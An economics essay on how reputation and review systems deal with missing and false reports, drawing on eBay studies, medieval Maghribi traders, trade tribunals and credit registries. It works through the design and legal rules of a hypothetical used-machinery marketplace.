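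Requiring proof of purchase discourages false complaints by rivals more than it discourages fake praise by sellers. Suppose a product sells for $20, costs the seller $6 to make and deliver, and carries a $3 marketplace fee. A seller who refunds a reviewer loses the fee and the product, so the fake review costs $9. A rival who wants to post a false complaint has to spend the full $20, and the target keeps $11 of it as profit. The rule discourages neither kind of fake review if whoever is behind it gains enough from each one.

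Paying for reports doesn't have to make them false. Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, let sellers offer buyers a reward for leaving feedback. Li, Tadelis and Zhou found in *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* that items with a reward sold nearly 30 percent more, and that the better sellers offered it. They argue that only a good seller would want to pay for truthful reports. Some of the extra sales may be due to the sellers' quality rather than the reward. In the Facebook groups, by contrast, buyers got their refund only for a five-star review, so even a bad seller could profit.

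These studies of false reviews used data from before language models could write convincing reviews at almost no cost. Fakes are now harder to spot from their wording, the method Anderson and Simester used, but a hotel booking or a product is no cheaper to buy. Sites that accept reviews from anyone have therefore probably become more vulnerable than sites that require a purchase. Repeating Mayzlin and colleagues' comparison using recent reviews would measure the difference.

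### Which fault is larger

On marketplaces that link every report to a deal, missing complaints seem to be a bigger problem than false ones. Dellarocas and Wood estimated that 210 in every 1,000 eBay purchases leave the buyer at least mildly unhappy. Even if only one in ten of those buyers has a serious complaint, there should be 21 serious complaints per 1,000 purchases. At the 0.39 percent rate reported by Nosko and Tadelis, buyers would leave only about four negative ratings, so about 17 serious complaints would be missing. The two estimates come from different years and kinds of goods, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the conclusion.

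On sites where anyone can post, false reviews are also a serious problem, and requiring proof of purchase removes many of them. Amazon is in between, since it can confirm a purchase but not what the buyer received for writing the review. In their Amazon study, He and colleagues chose products whose sellers were openly recruiting reviewers, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of all Amazon reviews is false.

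Buyers on eBay had simpler reasons for staying silent than hiding proof in order to cheat the next partner, such as fear of getting a bad rating in return or the bother of leaving one. The silence in these markets therefore doesn't confirm Ali and Miller's explanation that victims hide proof for that purpose. Proof wouldn't make leaving a rating much easier, but it could reduce the fear if it stopped sellers from retaliating with false accusations.

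Missing complaints also make false ones more damaging. If honest buyers posted all 21 serious complaints, four false ones would make up 16 percent of the total. If they post only four, the same four false complaints make up half. A marketplace can therefore reduce the harm from false complaints by getting more honest buyers to report, even if it can't detect which complaints are false.

To measure missing and false reports on the same scale, a marketplace would need to know how each deal went. Masterov, Mayer and Tadelis argue that it can work out much of this from records that buyers and sellers create as they trade, such as the messages they exchange after a sale. It could take a random sample of sales, including those without a rating, and use messages, delivery records and returns to sort the good deals from the bad. Bad deals without a complaint would count as concealment, and complaints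 about good deals would count as fabrication. To catch paid praise, the marketplace could also have its own staff buy a random selection of highly rated products and check their quality.

Such records would show how many reports are missing or false, but not whether requiring proof would change what people report. To test this, the marketplace could require a random half of its buyers to attach a photograph or a delivery record to any complaint, and let the rest complain without one. The rule would be worth the trouble if it mostly removed false complaints, but if it mostly stopped honest buyers from complaining about bad deals because they couldn't be bothered to find the evidence, it would add to the missing reports, which are already the larger problem.

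## What merchants, trade associations and lenders relied on

Medieval merchants entrusted goods to agents hundreds of miles away, without the records an online marketplace can use to check whether a sale took place. Diamond dealers, cotton traders and lenders have shared reports about one another for decades. Some of these groups set up a body to check claims, while others relied on letters and gossip.

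### Agents in the eleventh-century Mediterranean

The best-known case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands west of Egypt. Most of what historians know about them comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room in a synagogue in Fustat (Old Cairo) where people left unwanted papers that might contain the name of God. As Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) explain in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, a merchant in Fustat could save himself a voyage by having a trader in Palermo sell his goods. But the agent could sell them at one price, report a lower one and keep the difference.

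In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, Greif (1993) argued that a "coalition" of traders prevented agents from cheating by refusing to hire any agent who had cheated another member. Members did this without being forced, because an agent with a reputation for cheating had less future work to lose by cheating again.

Greif assumed that merchants would share what they knew, and Ali and Miller argue that his merchants had no reason to lie, because only the agents could cheat. But *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012), a reply to his critics, reports that 71 percent of the traders who appear repeatedly in the documents worked as both merchants and agents, compared with 21 percent in twelfth-century Genoa. About three quarters of agency relations were "formal friendships", in which two traders sold goods for each other without pay. A merchant who reported a cheat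 therefore also wanted others to trust him with their goods, and Ali and Miller's result fails when the same people act as both merchants and agents.

The Maghribis probably had less reason to keep quiet than Bob did when Carol was his only remaining partner. A typical Maghribi merchant dealt with about fifty others at a time (Bernstein 2019, *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*). If his partners were all equally valuable, losing one would cost him 2 percent of his future trade and hardly make him less trustworthy to the rest. He could also gain by speaking up because, as Greif notes, publicity put pressure on the agent to compensate him. *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (Harbord 2006) extended Greif's model to include traders' motives for sharing information and for working for one another without pay.

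### How traders supported what they wrote

A trader in Palermo couldn't show a merchant in Fustat what had happened, but he could make his letters easier to check. Bernstein describes how Khallūf ben Mūsā, a Palermo merchant, responded when he was accused of selling a partner's goods and keeping the money. He showed the partner's letter to other people, took out the goods in front of several friends and handed them to another trader. Another agent, accused of failing to sell some goods, brought witnesses to the warehouse to see that nobody would buy the goods. A third collected witnesses' statements about a load of flax and shipped them with the bales, because he thought the recipient didn't fully trust him.

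In these examples, the accused produced the evidence. An honest agent had good reason to do so, like the seller who labels a full box of apples. It was harder for a merchant to prove that an agent had cheated him. Merchants usually had several agents in the same port, whose letters reported prices and ship arrivals, so a merchant could compare one agent's account with the others'. The comparison might convince the merchant that he had been cheated, but an outsider would also need to know the agreed split of the profit and how much the agent had sent.

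Traders therefore often passed on accusations without evidence. Around 1055, Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, complained that others were shunning him because of a rumour that he had embezzled a Maghribi elder's money. He cursed the person who had passed it on "solely on the strength of what he heard". Greif cites the historian Jessica Goldberg's conclusion that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping his associates or finding new ones. Bernstein adds that Abūn was still writing to two important merchants four years later. An unproved accusation could evidently do lasting damage to someone who was probably innocent, even if it didn't drive him out of trade.

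Traders also remembered who had made false claims. Around 1040, Yaʿqūb ibn ʿAllān of Fustat accused a Tunisian agent of failing to send him the proceeds of a sale, and people who owed the agent money withheld it. In Greif's reading, the leader of the North African Jewish community comforted the agent by saying that Yaʿqūb had a history of such accusations. A Maghribi who lied about an agent risked losing his own credibility, unlike Ali and Miller's buyers.

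### Whether courts did the work

Edwards and Ogilvie dispute almost all of this. In 2008, they argued that the traders enforced contracts mainly through the legal system. By 2012, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, they held that the traders combined informal sanctions with legal ones, as European merchants did, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif points out that they changed their position on the courts but continued to reject his.

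Greif counts legal cases to show how rarely the Maghribi traders sued their agents. The sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain at most four disputes between the merchants and their agents. At most six of the 745 documents in the main published collection are court papers that might come from trade disputes. An earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), found that less than 1 percent of the documents' content concerned legal activity of any kind.

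These counts are not decisive because, as Greif himself notes, a small number of cases could mean either that the court was so effective that nobody dared to cheat or that it was useless. The court's powers are better evidence. The Jewish court could neither force a defendant to appear nor independently check an agent's accounts. One trader waited about ten years to sue a former partner, until he heard that the man had come to Fustat. Yaʿqūb appealed to the court several times without success, then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what the agent had done. In cases like his, the court mainly helped to make an accusation public.

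Bernstein also finds signs that the traders wrote mainly for one another. They usually dated their letters by day and month but left out the year, which courts required. In about a third of the written partnerships, a partner gave up the right to sue the one acting as agent. But the traders often used notaries, witnesses and standard contracts, which Goldberg takes as evidence that they valued legal protection. Bernstein replies that these formalities also make gossip more useful, because other traders can judge an agent's conduct only if they know what he promised to do.

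Greif makes the stronger case about the courts, but their weakness doesn't prove that a coalition replaced them. An agent of a great Fustat merchant might have stayed honest just to keep that merchant's business (bilateral enforcement). Goldberg takes a position between the two sides. *Making Reputation Work* (Goldberg 2011) accepts that the business community used reputation to enforce agreements, though not in the way Greif proposed, and Goldberg (2012) describes traders who used both personal gossip and legal mechanisms.

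Courts can also give victims a new reason to keep quiet. Greif argues that a merchant who expects compensation from a court may want to keep the dispute secret, because the cheat is more likely to be able to pay if other merchants keep employing him. About 15 percent of the content of the Maghribis' letters is about other traders' behaviour. By contrast, the historian Ricardo Court found thousands of letters in the archive of a sixteenth-century Genoese merchant family, but none told an outsider the details of a deal. The two sets of letters are centuries apart, so other differences may explain the contrast.

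### A judge who keeps a record

In 1990, Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast showed how a judge with no power to seize goods could still keep traders honest. Their paper, *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, was inspired by the Champagne fairs, where merchants from across Europe met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. In their model, traders never meet the same partner twice. The judge, whom they call the law merchant, offers a service with these steps:

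1. Before trading, each partner can pay to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. The partners trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. A partner who made a query can pay to bring a complaint.
4. If one partner was honest and the other cheated, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses.
6. The judge records any refusal and reveals it to future partners who ask.

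Suppose an honest trade earns each partner 1, a trader who cheats an honest partner earns 2 and the partner loses 1, and neither earns anything if both cheat. A query costs 0.1, a complaint costs 0.5 and damages are 1.2. Traders value each period 0.6 times as much as the one before, so all future honest trade, after paying for queries, is worth 0.9 × 0.6/0.4 = 1.35.

Nobody will deal honestly with a trader who has an unpaid judgment, so a cheat would rather pay 1.2 than lose 1.35. Cheating brings in only an extra 1, which is less than the 1.2 judgment, so it isn't worth doing. The victim is willing to complain because a complaint costs 0.5 and brings 1.2.

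Traders pay for a query even when their partners are honest and have no unpaid judgments to discover, because a trader who doesn't make a query can't complain afterwards. The partner would know this and cheat. Each trader pays 0.1 to protect a trade worth 1, and these payments support the judge even when there are no disputes.

More generally, the damages D must be high enough to cancel the gain from cheating but low enough that a cheat would rather pay than lose future trade. If Q is the cost of a query and δ is again the weight on the next period, the condition with these payoffs is:

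1 ≤ D ≤ (1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ)

The damages must also cover the cost of complaining. If δ were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the upper limit would be 0.9, and no level of damages would work.

Under this arrangement, victims have a motive to report cheating, which Bob lacked, because they get money for a true complaint. A cheat who pays can go on trading, much as he could if he were forgiven. The complaint itself is only a claim, and the proof comes from the judge, who the model assumes can always find out who cheated. If the judge sometimes made mistakes, traders might complain about honest partners. With the numbers above, a false complaint would be profitable if its chance of success were above about 42 percent.

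Judges can also be corrupt. Milgrom, North and Weingast consider a judge who demands a bribe from an honest trader and threatens to report a judgment that doesn't exist. In the equilibrium they describe, the trader refuses and stops using the judge, who loses that trader's fees. This can deter the judge even if the trader can't warn anyone else. Bribes to hide a real judgment are harder to prevent, because the cheat and the judge both gain and the next victim may never find out.

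The model is more useful for understanding how a record can work than for understanding medieval trade. Bernstein notes that legal historians have largely discredited the idea of a common body of merchants' law in medieval Europe. In a study of the Champagne fairs, Edwards and Ogilvie argued that public institutions enforced contracts there.

### Arbitration in diamonds and cotton

Modern trade associations offer clearer examples of private judges. Bernstein's articles on the American diamond trade (1992) and cotton trade (2001) describe tribunals that settle disputes between members. The diamond tribunal keeps both the dispute and its outcome secret as long as the losing side obeys the award. If that side refuses, the tribunal publicises the wrongdoing and the trader also faces expulsion. The Memphis Cotton Exchange keeps disputes secret in the same way. Another cotton tribunal publishes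 its decisions without the parties' names.

As in the law merchant model, the public record shows who refused to pay, and omits anyone who cheated and then made amends. Refusal is much easier to prove than the original offence. Dealers may disagree about whether a diamond matched its description, but the association can easily check whether someone has paid an award. Other members can then act on a published finding without judging the dispute themselves.

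However, most reports in these trades never reach a tribunal. Arbitrators hear few disputes compared with the number of deals, and one cotton dealer told Bernstein that most serious breaches "are known within a day". Bernstein argues that the tribunals affect this gossip mainly by making false accusations riskier. An accused trader can point out that the accuser never brought a case or, if there was an award, that the trader obeyed it. An accuser who could have sought a ruling but didn't looks less credible, which is the logic of unravelling applied to the person making the claim.

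That inference can be unfair to victims of small frauds. If bringing a case costs $2,000 in time and fees, a dealer who has lost $1,000 won't bother, even with good evidence. Secrecy also lets a dealer who often cheats keep a clean public record by always paying the award. New partners then have to rely on gossip to learn about the cheating.

Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the Maghribis' gossip could not have been accurate enough without a tribunal. Bernstein disagrees, partly because even trades that have a tribunal rely mostly on gossip. The Maghribis could also ask respected merchants to mediate disputes. These mediators couldn't enforce their opinions, but a trader who ignored them would probably have harmed his reputation.

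Tribunals do better when the rules depend on facts that outsiders can check, and Bernstein finds that most trade associations with their own trading rules have written them with this in mind. For example, the National Grain and Feed Association lets traders agree to use weights taken under the supervision of government-licensed officials. The weight is certified before anyone has a reason to dispute it, so buyers can easily prove a real shortage but can't easily invent one.

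### Supplier councils

In some industries, the people who need to report on a powerful partner rarely talk to each other. Bernstein (2016), in *Beyond Relational Contracts*, studied manufacturers and their parts suppliers, and argued that connections among these firms help enforce their agreements. As Ali and Miller describe her findings, the contracts list the supplier's obligations in great detail but contain little about the manufacturer's. A manufacturer could take a supplier's new design and invite other firms to bid for the work, and the supplier would have no legal remedy.

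Harley-Davidson, the motorcycle maker, set up a council where its most important suppliers could talk to one another. The suppliers could warn each other if the company mistreated one of them, which made its promises more believable.

Ali and Miller regard this, like franchising, as a case where only one side can cheat. The detailed contracts may also protect the manufacturer from extortion, because they make it possible to check the accuser's own work, as Barron and Guo recommend. A supplier with good delivery and defect records can show that it did its job, and one with poor records can't easily blame the manufacturer for losing a contract. Based on an interview at Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, Bernstein reports that purchasing managers would rather share specific facts, such as a partner's error rate, than general impressions.

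Even with a council, suppliers who hope to win the manufacturer's next order may not want to criticise it in front of their rivals.

### What lenders can check

A lender hands over money before the borrower decides whether to repay, so only the borrower can default. Ali and Miller's reasoning implies that lenders should be willing to tell each other who has defaulted. But lenders compete for good borrowers, which gives them a reason to hide a borrower's good record. Suppose a bank charges a reliable firm 12 percent a year on a $100,000 loan, and other banks would charge 9 percent if they knew how reliable the firm was. An honest report could then cost the bank $3,000 a year.

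A bank can mislead its rivals more easily about a borrower's credit rating than about a missed payment. A missed payment shows up in both the lender's and the borrower's accounts, but a rating is the bank's own opinion, and nobody else can be sure what the bank really thinks.

Mariassunta Giannetti, José Liberti and Jason Sturgess showed in *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (2017) that some banks distort credit ratings they are required to share. They studied a public credit registry in Argentina that began to reveal banks' ratings of their borrowers to competitors. Before they had to share the ratings, banks downgraded good borrowers about whom they had favourable private information. They also upgraded weak borrowers who owed money to several banks, so that the other banks wouldn't rush to withdraw their loans. Compulsory reporting is therefore safer for payment histories than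 for opinions such as ratings.

*How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form* (2022), by Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, studied a voluntary American bureau for business loans that let lenders see others' files only if they shared their own. Lenders weighed the chance to enter new markets against the risk of losing existing customers. Those that initially stayed out lost borrowers to those that joined, which eventually pushed them to join too. Credit became easier to get, but only for good borrowers in markets where many lenders took part.

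Lenders had to share information to receive it, which gave them a stronger motive to report than Ali and Miller's buyers have. That rule alone would still have let a member share its bad loans and hide its best customers. The bureau dealt with this by collecting payment records directly from members' computer systems. Lenders could choose whether to join, but members had little control over which loans were reported.

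In France, notaries connected borrowers with lenders long before most people could use a bank. They drew up loan contracts and kept the originals, so they could often check a client's debts and property instead of taking the client's word for them. In *Dark Matter Credit* (2019), Philip Hoffman, Gilles Postel-Vinay and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal estimate that this system allowed nearly a third of French families to borrow in 1740. Lending over longer distances grew in the nineteenth century as notaries shared what they knew about borrowers.

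Ali and Miller suggest that this market succeeded partly because notaries, acting for lenders, had reason to tell the truth about defaults. They also note that the book concentrates on a different temptation, which was to refer a client with bad credit to a colleague elsewhere. The book's model assumes that notaries would report honestly on colleagues who did this. The history fits Ali and Miller's theory but doesn't test it, because notaries had documents as well as incentives to be honest, and the growth of lending alone can't show which mattered more.

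### What the surviving records leave out

The Geniza has a similar limitation. Bernstein points out that 85 percent of the letters went to a few leading merchants in Fustat or to others there who dealt with them directly. Very few letters sent from Fustat survive, so if these merchants wrote to other ports to denounce an agent, historians would rarely see those letters. The scarcity of accusations is therefore weak evidence that traders didn't make them.

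The letters probably also make the system look more effective than it was. All five letters at the centre of the dispute about the coalition involve large or well-connected merchants. Small agents had good reason to fear a leading merchant, who could ruin their reputation in several ports. Disputes between powerful families could end quite differently. The Tahertis of Tunisia melted down a shipment of silver that the Fustat merchant Ibn ʿAwkal had told them to send to Spain, yet the two families kept trading for the next four years. Hardly any evidence survives about how two small traders in Palermo and Tunisia would have settled such a quarrel.

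Reporting systems that failed are even harder to study, because they seldom leave an archive or attract a historian. Suppose that 80 trade associations had tribunals and 20 did not, and that 30 percent of each group survived. Someone who studied only the survivors would find tribunals in 24 of 30 associations and might conclude that tribunals help associations to last, even though associations without them survived at the same rate.

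Studies of lenders can partly avoid this problem, since Liberti and colleagues could compare lenders that joined the bureau early with those that held out. Historians could do something similar by searching court files and newspapers for trade associations that closed, and recording whether each had checked its members' claims. Following a single association before and after it set up a tribunal would also help, especially if its members, goods and methods of payment stayed much the same.

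## What a reputation system should verify

Suppose a company is setting up an online marketplace for used machinery. Ann is a dealer with a milling machine to sell for $40,000, and Bob owns a factory that needs one. If she ships it and sends him an invoice, he could keep the machine and refuse to pay, claiming that it doesn't work. She could ship it with a worn gearbox that will cost $10,000 to replace. Either of them could gain by cheating, so victims may prefer to hide what happened to them. The marketplace can check four things about the sale:

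| What the marketplace can prove | How | Fault it reduces | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a deal took place | Its own sales records | Fabrication by people who never traded, and concealment if others can see the records | Fabrication by real customers |
| What the seller delivered | Independent inspection | Fabrication about the machine, and extortion by buyers who want money back | Concealment, since a buyer need not ask for an inspection |
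| What the buyer paid | Payment through the marketplace | False claims of non-payment, including those a seller makes in retaliation | Extortion by buyers who have already paid |
| What the accuser did | Payment records, the machine's running log and access for an inspector | Extortion by buyers who broke the machine themselves | Retaliation, since a seller can refuse to deal with the buyer again |

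Inspection is the most expensive of these checks, so the marketplace should first see how far it can reduce the temptation to cheat.

### Paying before delivery

The marketplace could ask Bob to pay the $40,000 into an escrow account it controls before Ann ships the machine, and release it to her when the carrier confirms delivery. Bob could no longer avoid paying, so only Ann would be tempted to cheat. He could therefore report a bad machine without making anyone trust him less.

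If the marketplace releases the money only when Bob approves, he can withhold payment for a sound machine just as he could with an invoice. Even a dispute he is bound to lose would give him some leverage, because the delay costs Ann money. If she borrows at 12 percent a year, having $40,000 tied up for 60 days costs her about $790, so she might pay him several hundred dollars to drop an invented complaint. Settling disputes within five days would cut that cost to about $66.

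Alternatively, Ann could ship first and Bob could refuse to pay for a machine that doesn't match its description. Ali and Miller point out that supply contracts often give buyers this right when courts can't enforce quality. Then only Bob would be tempted to cheat, and sellers could report honestly on buyers. But Bob may buy one machine every five years, while Ann sells one every month. She would lose much more from a bad reputation, so it makes sense for her to be the one tempted to cheat.

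Some buyers won't pay the full price in advance. Ali and Miller suggest, without working it out, that the threat of losing one partner could keep one side honest while ostracism restrains the other. For example, Bob might pay $36,000 in advance and $4,000 after a month's use. He would pay the last instalment if his future dealings with Ann were worth more than $4,000 to him. That is plausible for a regular customer but not for a factory that buys once.

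Escrow is also less helpful if Bob is a dealer who plans to resell the machine to Carol, since he may then want to hide that Ann cheated him. For traders like him, the marketplace needs a way to show that a report is missing.

### Publishing the number of deals

With escrow, the marketplace already knows how many sales each dealer has completed, so it can publish that number beside the number of reports. The comparison would be more informative if most satisfied buyers filed a report.

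Suppose 60 percent of satisfied buyers report, but only 30 percent of dissatisfied ones do. A dealer who ships a faulty machine in one sale out of ten will get no report on 43 percent of sales, compared with 49 percent for a dealer who does so in three out of ten. Carol would have to see about 275 sales before the gap reached two standard deviations, enough to distinguish it clearly from chance. Ann would need 23 years to make that many sales. If 90 percent of satisfied buyers reported, the two figures would be 16 and 28 percent, and about 50 sales would be enough.

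Carol also can't tell from a total whether Bob has dealt with Ann. The marketplace would have to publish a list of each dealer's partners for her to know that.

Dealers have good commercial reasons to object to such publicity. Rivals could work out a dealer's turnover from the total and use the list of partners to approach its customers. Publishing a range instead would hide too much, since a dealer with 20 reports and "20 to 49 deals" could have anywhere from 0 to 29 missing reports. Publishing the share of deals with a report would reveal the total, because 20 reports covering half of a dealer's sales means 40 sales. The marketplace could keep the exact figures private and put a warning on dealers with unusually many customers who filed no report, but traders would then have to trust a company that earns its commission from those dealers.

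Deal records can also expose the people who complain. eBay waited for ten reports before showing sellers their anonymous scores. If Ann sells 12 machines a year and half of her buyers report, she will take 20 months to collect that many. Other buyers would go without a warning during that time, but if the marketplace publishes sooner, she may guess who complained.

### Checking both sides of a complaint

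Suppose Bob reports that the gearbox failed in the first week. Ann may have shipped it worn out, or Bob may have run it without oil. Bob may also have offered to keep quiet for $10,000. Barron and Guo's remedy for extortion is to check the accuser's conduct, which here means checking whether Bob paid and how he treated the machine.

Escrow settles whether Bob paid. To establish the machine's condition when it was shipped, an inspector could record its serial number, its running hours and the result of a test cut before it leaves Ann's yard. If Bob complains, a second inspector repeats the test. Without the earlier record, the second inspector could confirm that the gearbox is broken but might not be able to tell who broke it.

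If each visit costs $600, the first inspection adds 1.5 percent to the cost of Ann's machine, but 40 percent to the cost of a $1,500 drill. For cheap machines, the marketplace would probably do better to rely on unproved reports and accept that some will be false.

It could pay for the second inspection by asking Bob for a $600 deposit, which he gets back if the inspector confirms the fault. Let e be the chance that the inspector wrongly confirms an invented fault. A false claim for $10,000 is then profitable if:

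e × 10,000 > (1 − e) × 600

This holds when e is above about 5.7 percent. With a less accurate inspector, the marketplace would need a larger deposit, which some honest buyers couldn't afford. The deposit does little to discourage true complaints about serious faults. If the inspector misses one real fault in ten, Bob still expects to gain $8,940 by claiming for the gearbox.

Ann has little reason to rate Bob, since he has already paid. The marketplace can therefore leave out ratings of buyers, so that sellers can't retaliate against critics with bad ratings, as eBay's sellers did. Ann can still refuse to sell to Bob again, so he may keep quiet if she is the only dealer who stocks the parts he needs.

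### How long a bad record should last

In Ali and Miller's model of private meetings, forgiving cheaters gives victims a reason to report them. The marketplace needs this incentive mainly for dealers who both buy and sell. Buyers who pay first will report honestly without it, but letting penalties expire still limits the harm from an inspector's mistake and gives a dealer who has improved a reason to stay.

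The record must last long enough to deter cheating. Suppose Ann earns $4,000 a month from honest sales and can save $10,000 by shipping the bad gearbox. If one faulty shipment in three leads to a confirmed complaint, and buyers then avoid her completely, the record has to stay up for at least seven and a half months. If the record only reduces her sales by a quarter, that minimum rises to 30 months.

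None of this works if Ann can register under a new name. In May 2026, the US government and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company that arranged home repairs. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the company had used scores of made-up business names and created thousands of online profiles for firms that didn't exist. The plaintiffs also allege that it posted fake five-star reviews to dilute real one-star ones. Dilution is easy when reviews are free to post. Adding 40 five-star reviews to ten one-star reviews raises the average from 1 to 4.2. The machinery marketplace should therefore check who owns each dealership and carry the record over when the owner opens another.

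### Paying for reports

To get more satisfied buyers to file reports, the marketplace could take $25 off the next fee of every buyer who files one. The credit should be the same for praise and complaints, and the marketplace should fund it so that Ann can't choose which buyers to reward. The credit should also be smaller than the commission on the sale, or traders could profit by staging sham sales. With a 3 percent commission, a $25 credit would be too large for any sale below about $833.

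A flat payment doesn't reward accuracy, so the form should ask for the serial number, the running hours and the result of a test cut, which the marketplace can check against the inspection record.

Ann can also offer Bob far more than $25 to say nothing. If the marketplace requires refunds to go through its own account, it can count them even when neither trader reports a problem. Sellers might then give fewer goodwill refunds, and some would pay refunds in cash to hide them from the marketplace.

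### Signed receipts and shared ledgers

A digital signature can show who agreed to the terms of a sale. Ann has a secret key and a matching public key that anyone can look up. Her software uses the secret key to calculate a code from the text of the receipt. Other people can check the code with the public key, and the check fails if even one digit of the price has changed. An outside timestamping service can confirm that the receipt existed by a certain time.

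A shared ledger is a list of records that several organisations keep copies of. Each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the previous one, so if somebody alters an old entry, it no longer matches those that follow and participants can see the tampering.

In the machinery marketplace, Ann and Bob could sign the price, serial number and agreed tests before shipping, and Bob could sign again on delivery. If the second signature were missing, others could see that the deal had no recorded ending. This is much like the public repository that Ali and Miller's referee suggested. The signatures would prove which keys approved the receipt and when, but not that the gearbox was sound. Bob may have signed for an unopened crate, or he and Ann may have signed for a sale that never happened. An inspector could sign too, but that signature is only as reliable as the inspection. A thief with Ann's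 secret key could also sign in her name.

A ledger is more useful against people who delete reports. Pei's traders could erase bad signals because nobody could tell that any were missing. If the marketplace gave each reporter a signed receipt and put a fingerprint of every report on the ledger, outsiders could compare the number of reports received with the number displayed. But the ledger would not help with a complaint that Bob never filed.

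The marketplace itself may want to hide complaints, since bad reviews reduce sales. In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced five investigations (*Fake and misleading reviews*). One was into whether Autotrader, a car sales site, had failed to publish some one-star reviews moderated by Feefo and had left them out of its star ratings. The CMA had not decided whether either company had broken the law.

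A permanent ledger conflicts with letting bad records expire. The marketplace could keep only a fingerprint of each report on the ledger and store the text elsewhere, deleting it on schedule. But a rival who had saved a copy of the text could still use the fingerprint to prove the copy was genuine. Expiry would therefore control only what the marketplace itself displays and counts.

### When photographs are no longer proof

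Bob can most easily support his complaint by sending a photograph of a cracked gearbox. This used to be fairly good evidence, because he would have needed a cracked gearbox or some skill at editing. Image generators can now add a convincing crack to a photograph of an undamaged one for almost nothing, so such a photograph is now less like verifiable evidence and more like cheap talk.

AI can also make fake written reviews sound fluent and highly convincing, as the CMA warns shoppers. In the US, the FTC took action in 2024 against Rytr, whose writing assistant included a tool for generating consumer reviews, but the agency later reopened the settled case and vacated its order (DLA Piper, 2025). Marketplaces can't count on regulators to keep such tools off the market.

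Ann can alter photographs too, for instance by removing the rust from the pictures in her listing, but Bob will see the rust when the machine arrives. If Bob alters his picture of the gearbox, nobody might ever compare it with the gearbox. The marketplace should therefore be more suspicious of photographs in refund claims than of those in listings.

A camera that signs its pictures would help show that nobody edited the file, but Bob could still photograph a different gearbox, or a printed picture of one. For a $10,000 claim, the inspector should use the photograph only to decide where to look. For a $200 claim, it might be cheaper to ask Bob to send back the broken part.

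The marketplace could inspect a random sample of the claims it would otherwise pay based on a photograph, to estimate how often buyers fake such pictures. Telling buyers about these checks would probably reduce the number of fakes. If the inspector always spots a false claim, a one in ten chance of inspection and a $3,000 penalty give a dishonest buyer an expected loss of $300, enough to make a false $200 claim unprofitable.

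### What the law requires

The US, the UK and the European Union all ban businesses from posting or commissioning fake reviews, but they differ on whether a site must check the reviews other people post.

The US rule took full effect in October 2024. It covers reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. FTC staff say in published answers to businesses that a company that only hosts reviews has no duty under the rule to investigate whether they are fake. It may also pay for reviews, as long as it does not state or imply that they must be positive or negative.

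Enforcement in the US began slowly. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 22 December, threatened civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) reports that ten companies received such letters and the first two public cases followed in April and May. These were the suit against Premium Home Service and a case against TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. The FTC alleged that TruHeight used reviews by its own employees and gave customers free products or discounts for five-star reviews. The final order requires TruHeight and its two principals to pay $750,000 of a $4 million judgment, and covers their unsupported health claims as well.

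The UK requires more of websites. Since April 2025, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has required businesses that publish reviews to take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to keep fake ones out and remove any that appear. The possible steps listed in the CMA's guidance on the Act, *Fake reviews* (2025), include checking that a reviewer has used the product, but this isn't a fixed duty. A site shouldn't turn away a real user, such as someone who got a lathe as a gift, merely because somebody else bought the product. A marketplace that accepts reports only from the person who paid would therefore be too strict.

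The European Union puts more weight on disclosure. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, requires sites to tell consumers whether and how they check that reviewers have bought or used the product. A site can't present its reviews as coming from real customers unless it takes reasonable steps to verify this. These rules have applied since May 2022, and national authorities enforce them.

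The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Before it opened the five investigations in March, it had checked more than 100 businesses that publish reviews and sent advisory letters to 54, and 90 percent of those made changes. All five investigations were still open in mid-October, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026).

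British law also affects several of the marketplace's other choices. Under the Act, removing bad reviews while keeping good ones counts as misleading, so the marketplace should let both expire on the same schedule. If it pays for reports, it must disclose this to readers. Under the CMA's guidance, businesses should not make help with a dispute conditional on the customer posting no bad review, which is the bargain Ann would like to strike with Bob. While an inspector looks into a suspicious complaint, the marketplace should consider keeping it out of Ann's average, which would also make a threat to file a false complaint less frightening.

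The American rule protects reviewers from retaliation more than it protects sellers from extortion. It forbids anyone to suppress a review through intimidation, groundless legal threats or knowingly false public accusations. But FTC staff note that ordinary consumers can't be liable under the rule for what they write, so it wouldn't cover a hobbyist who threatened Ann with a false review, though other laws might.

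These rules would not cover many sales of used machinery. The British Act and the European directive protect consumers, and Bob is buying for his factory. The American rule also refers to consumers' reviews but doesn't define "consumer", so it is less clear whether it covers business buyers. A marketplace that serves only businesses would therefore have to write most of these protections into its own contracts with traders.
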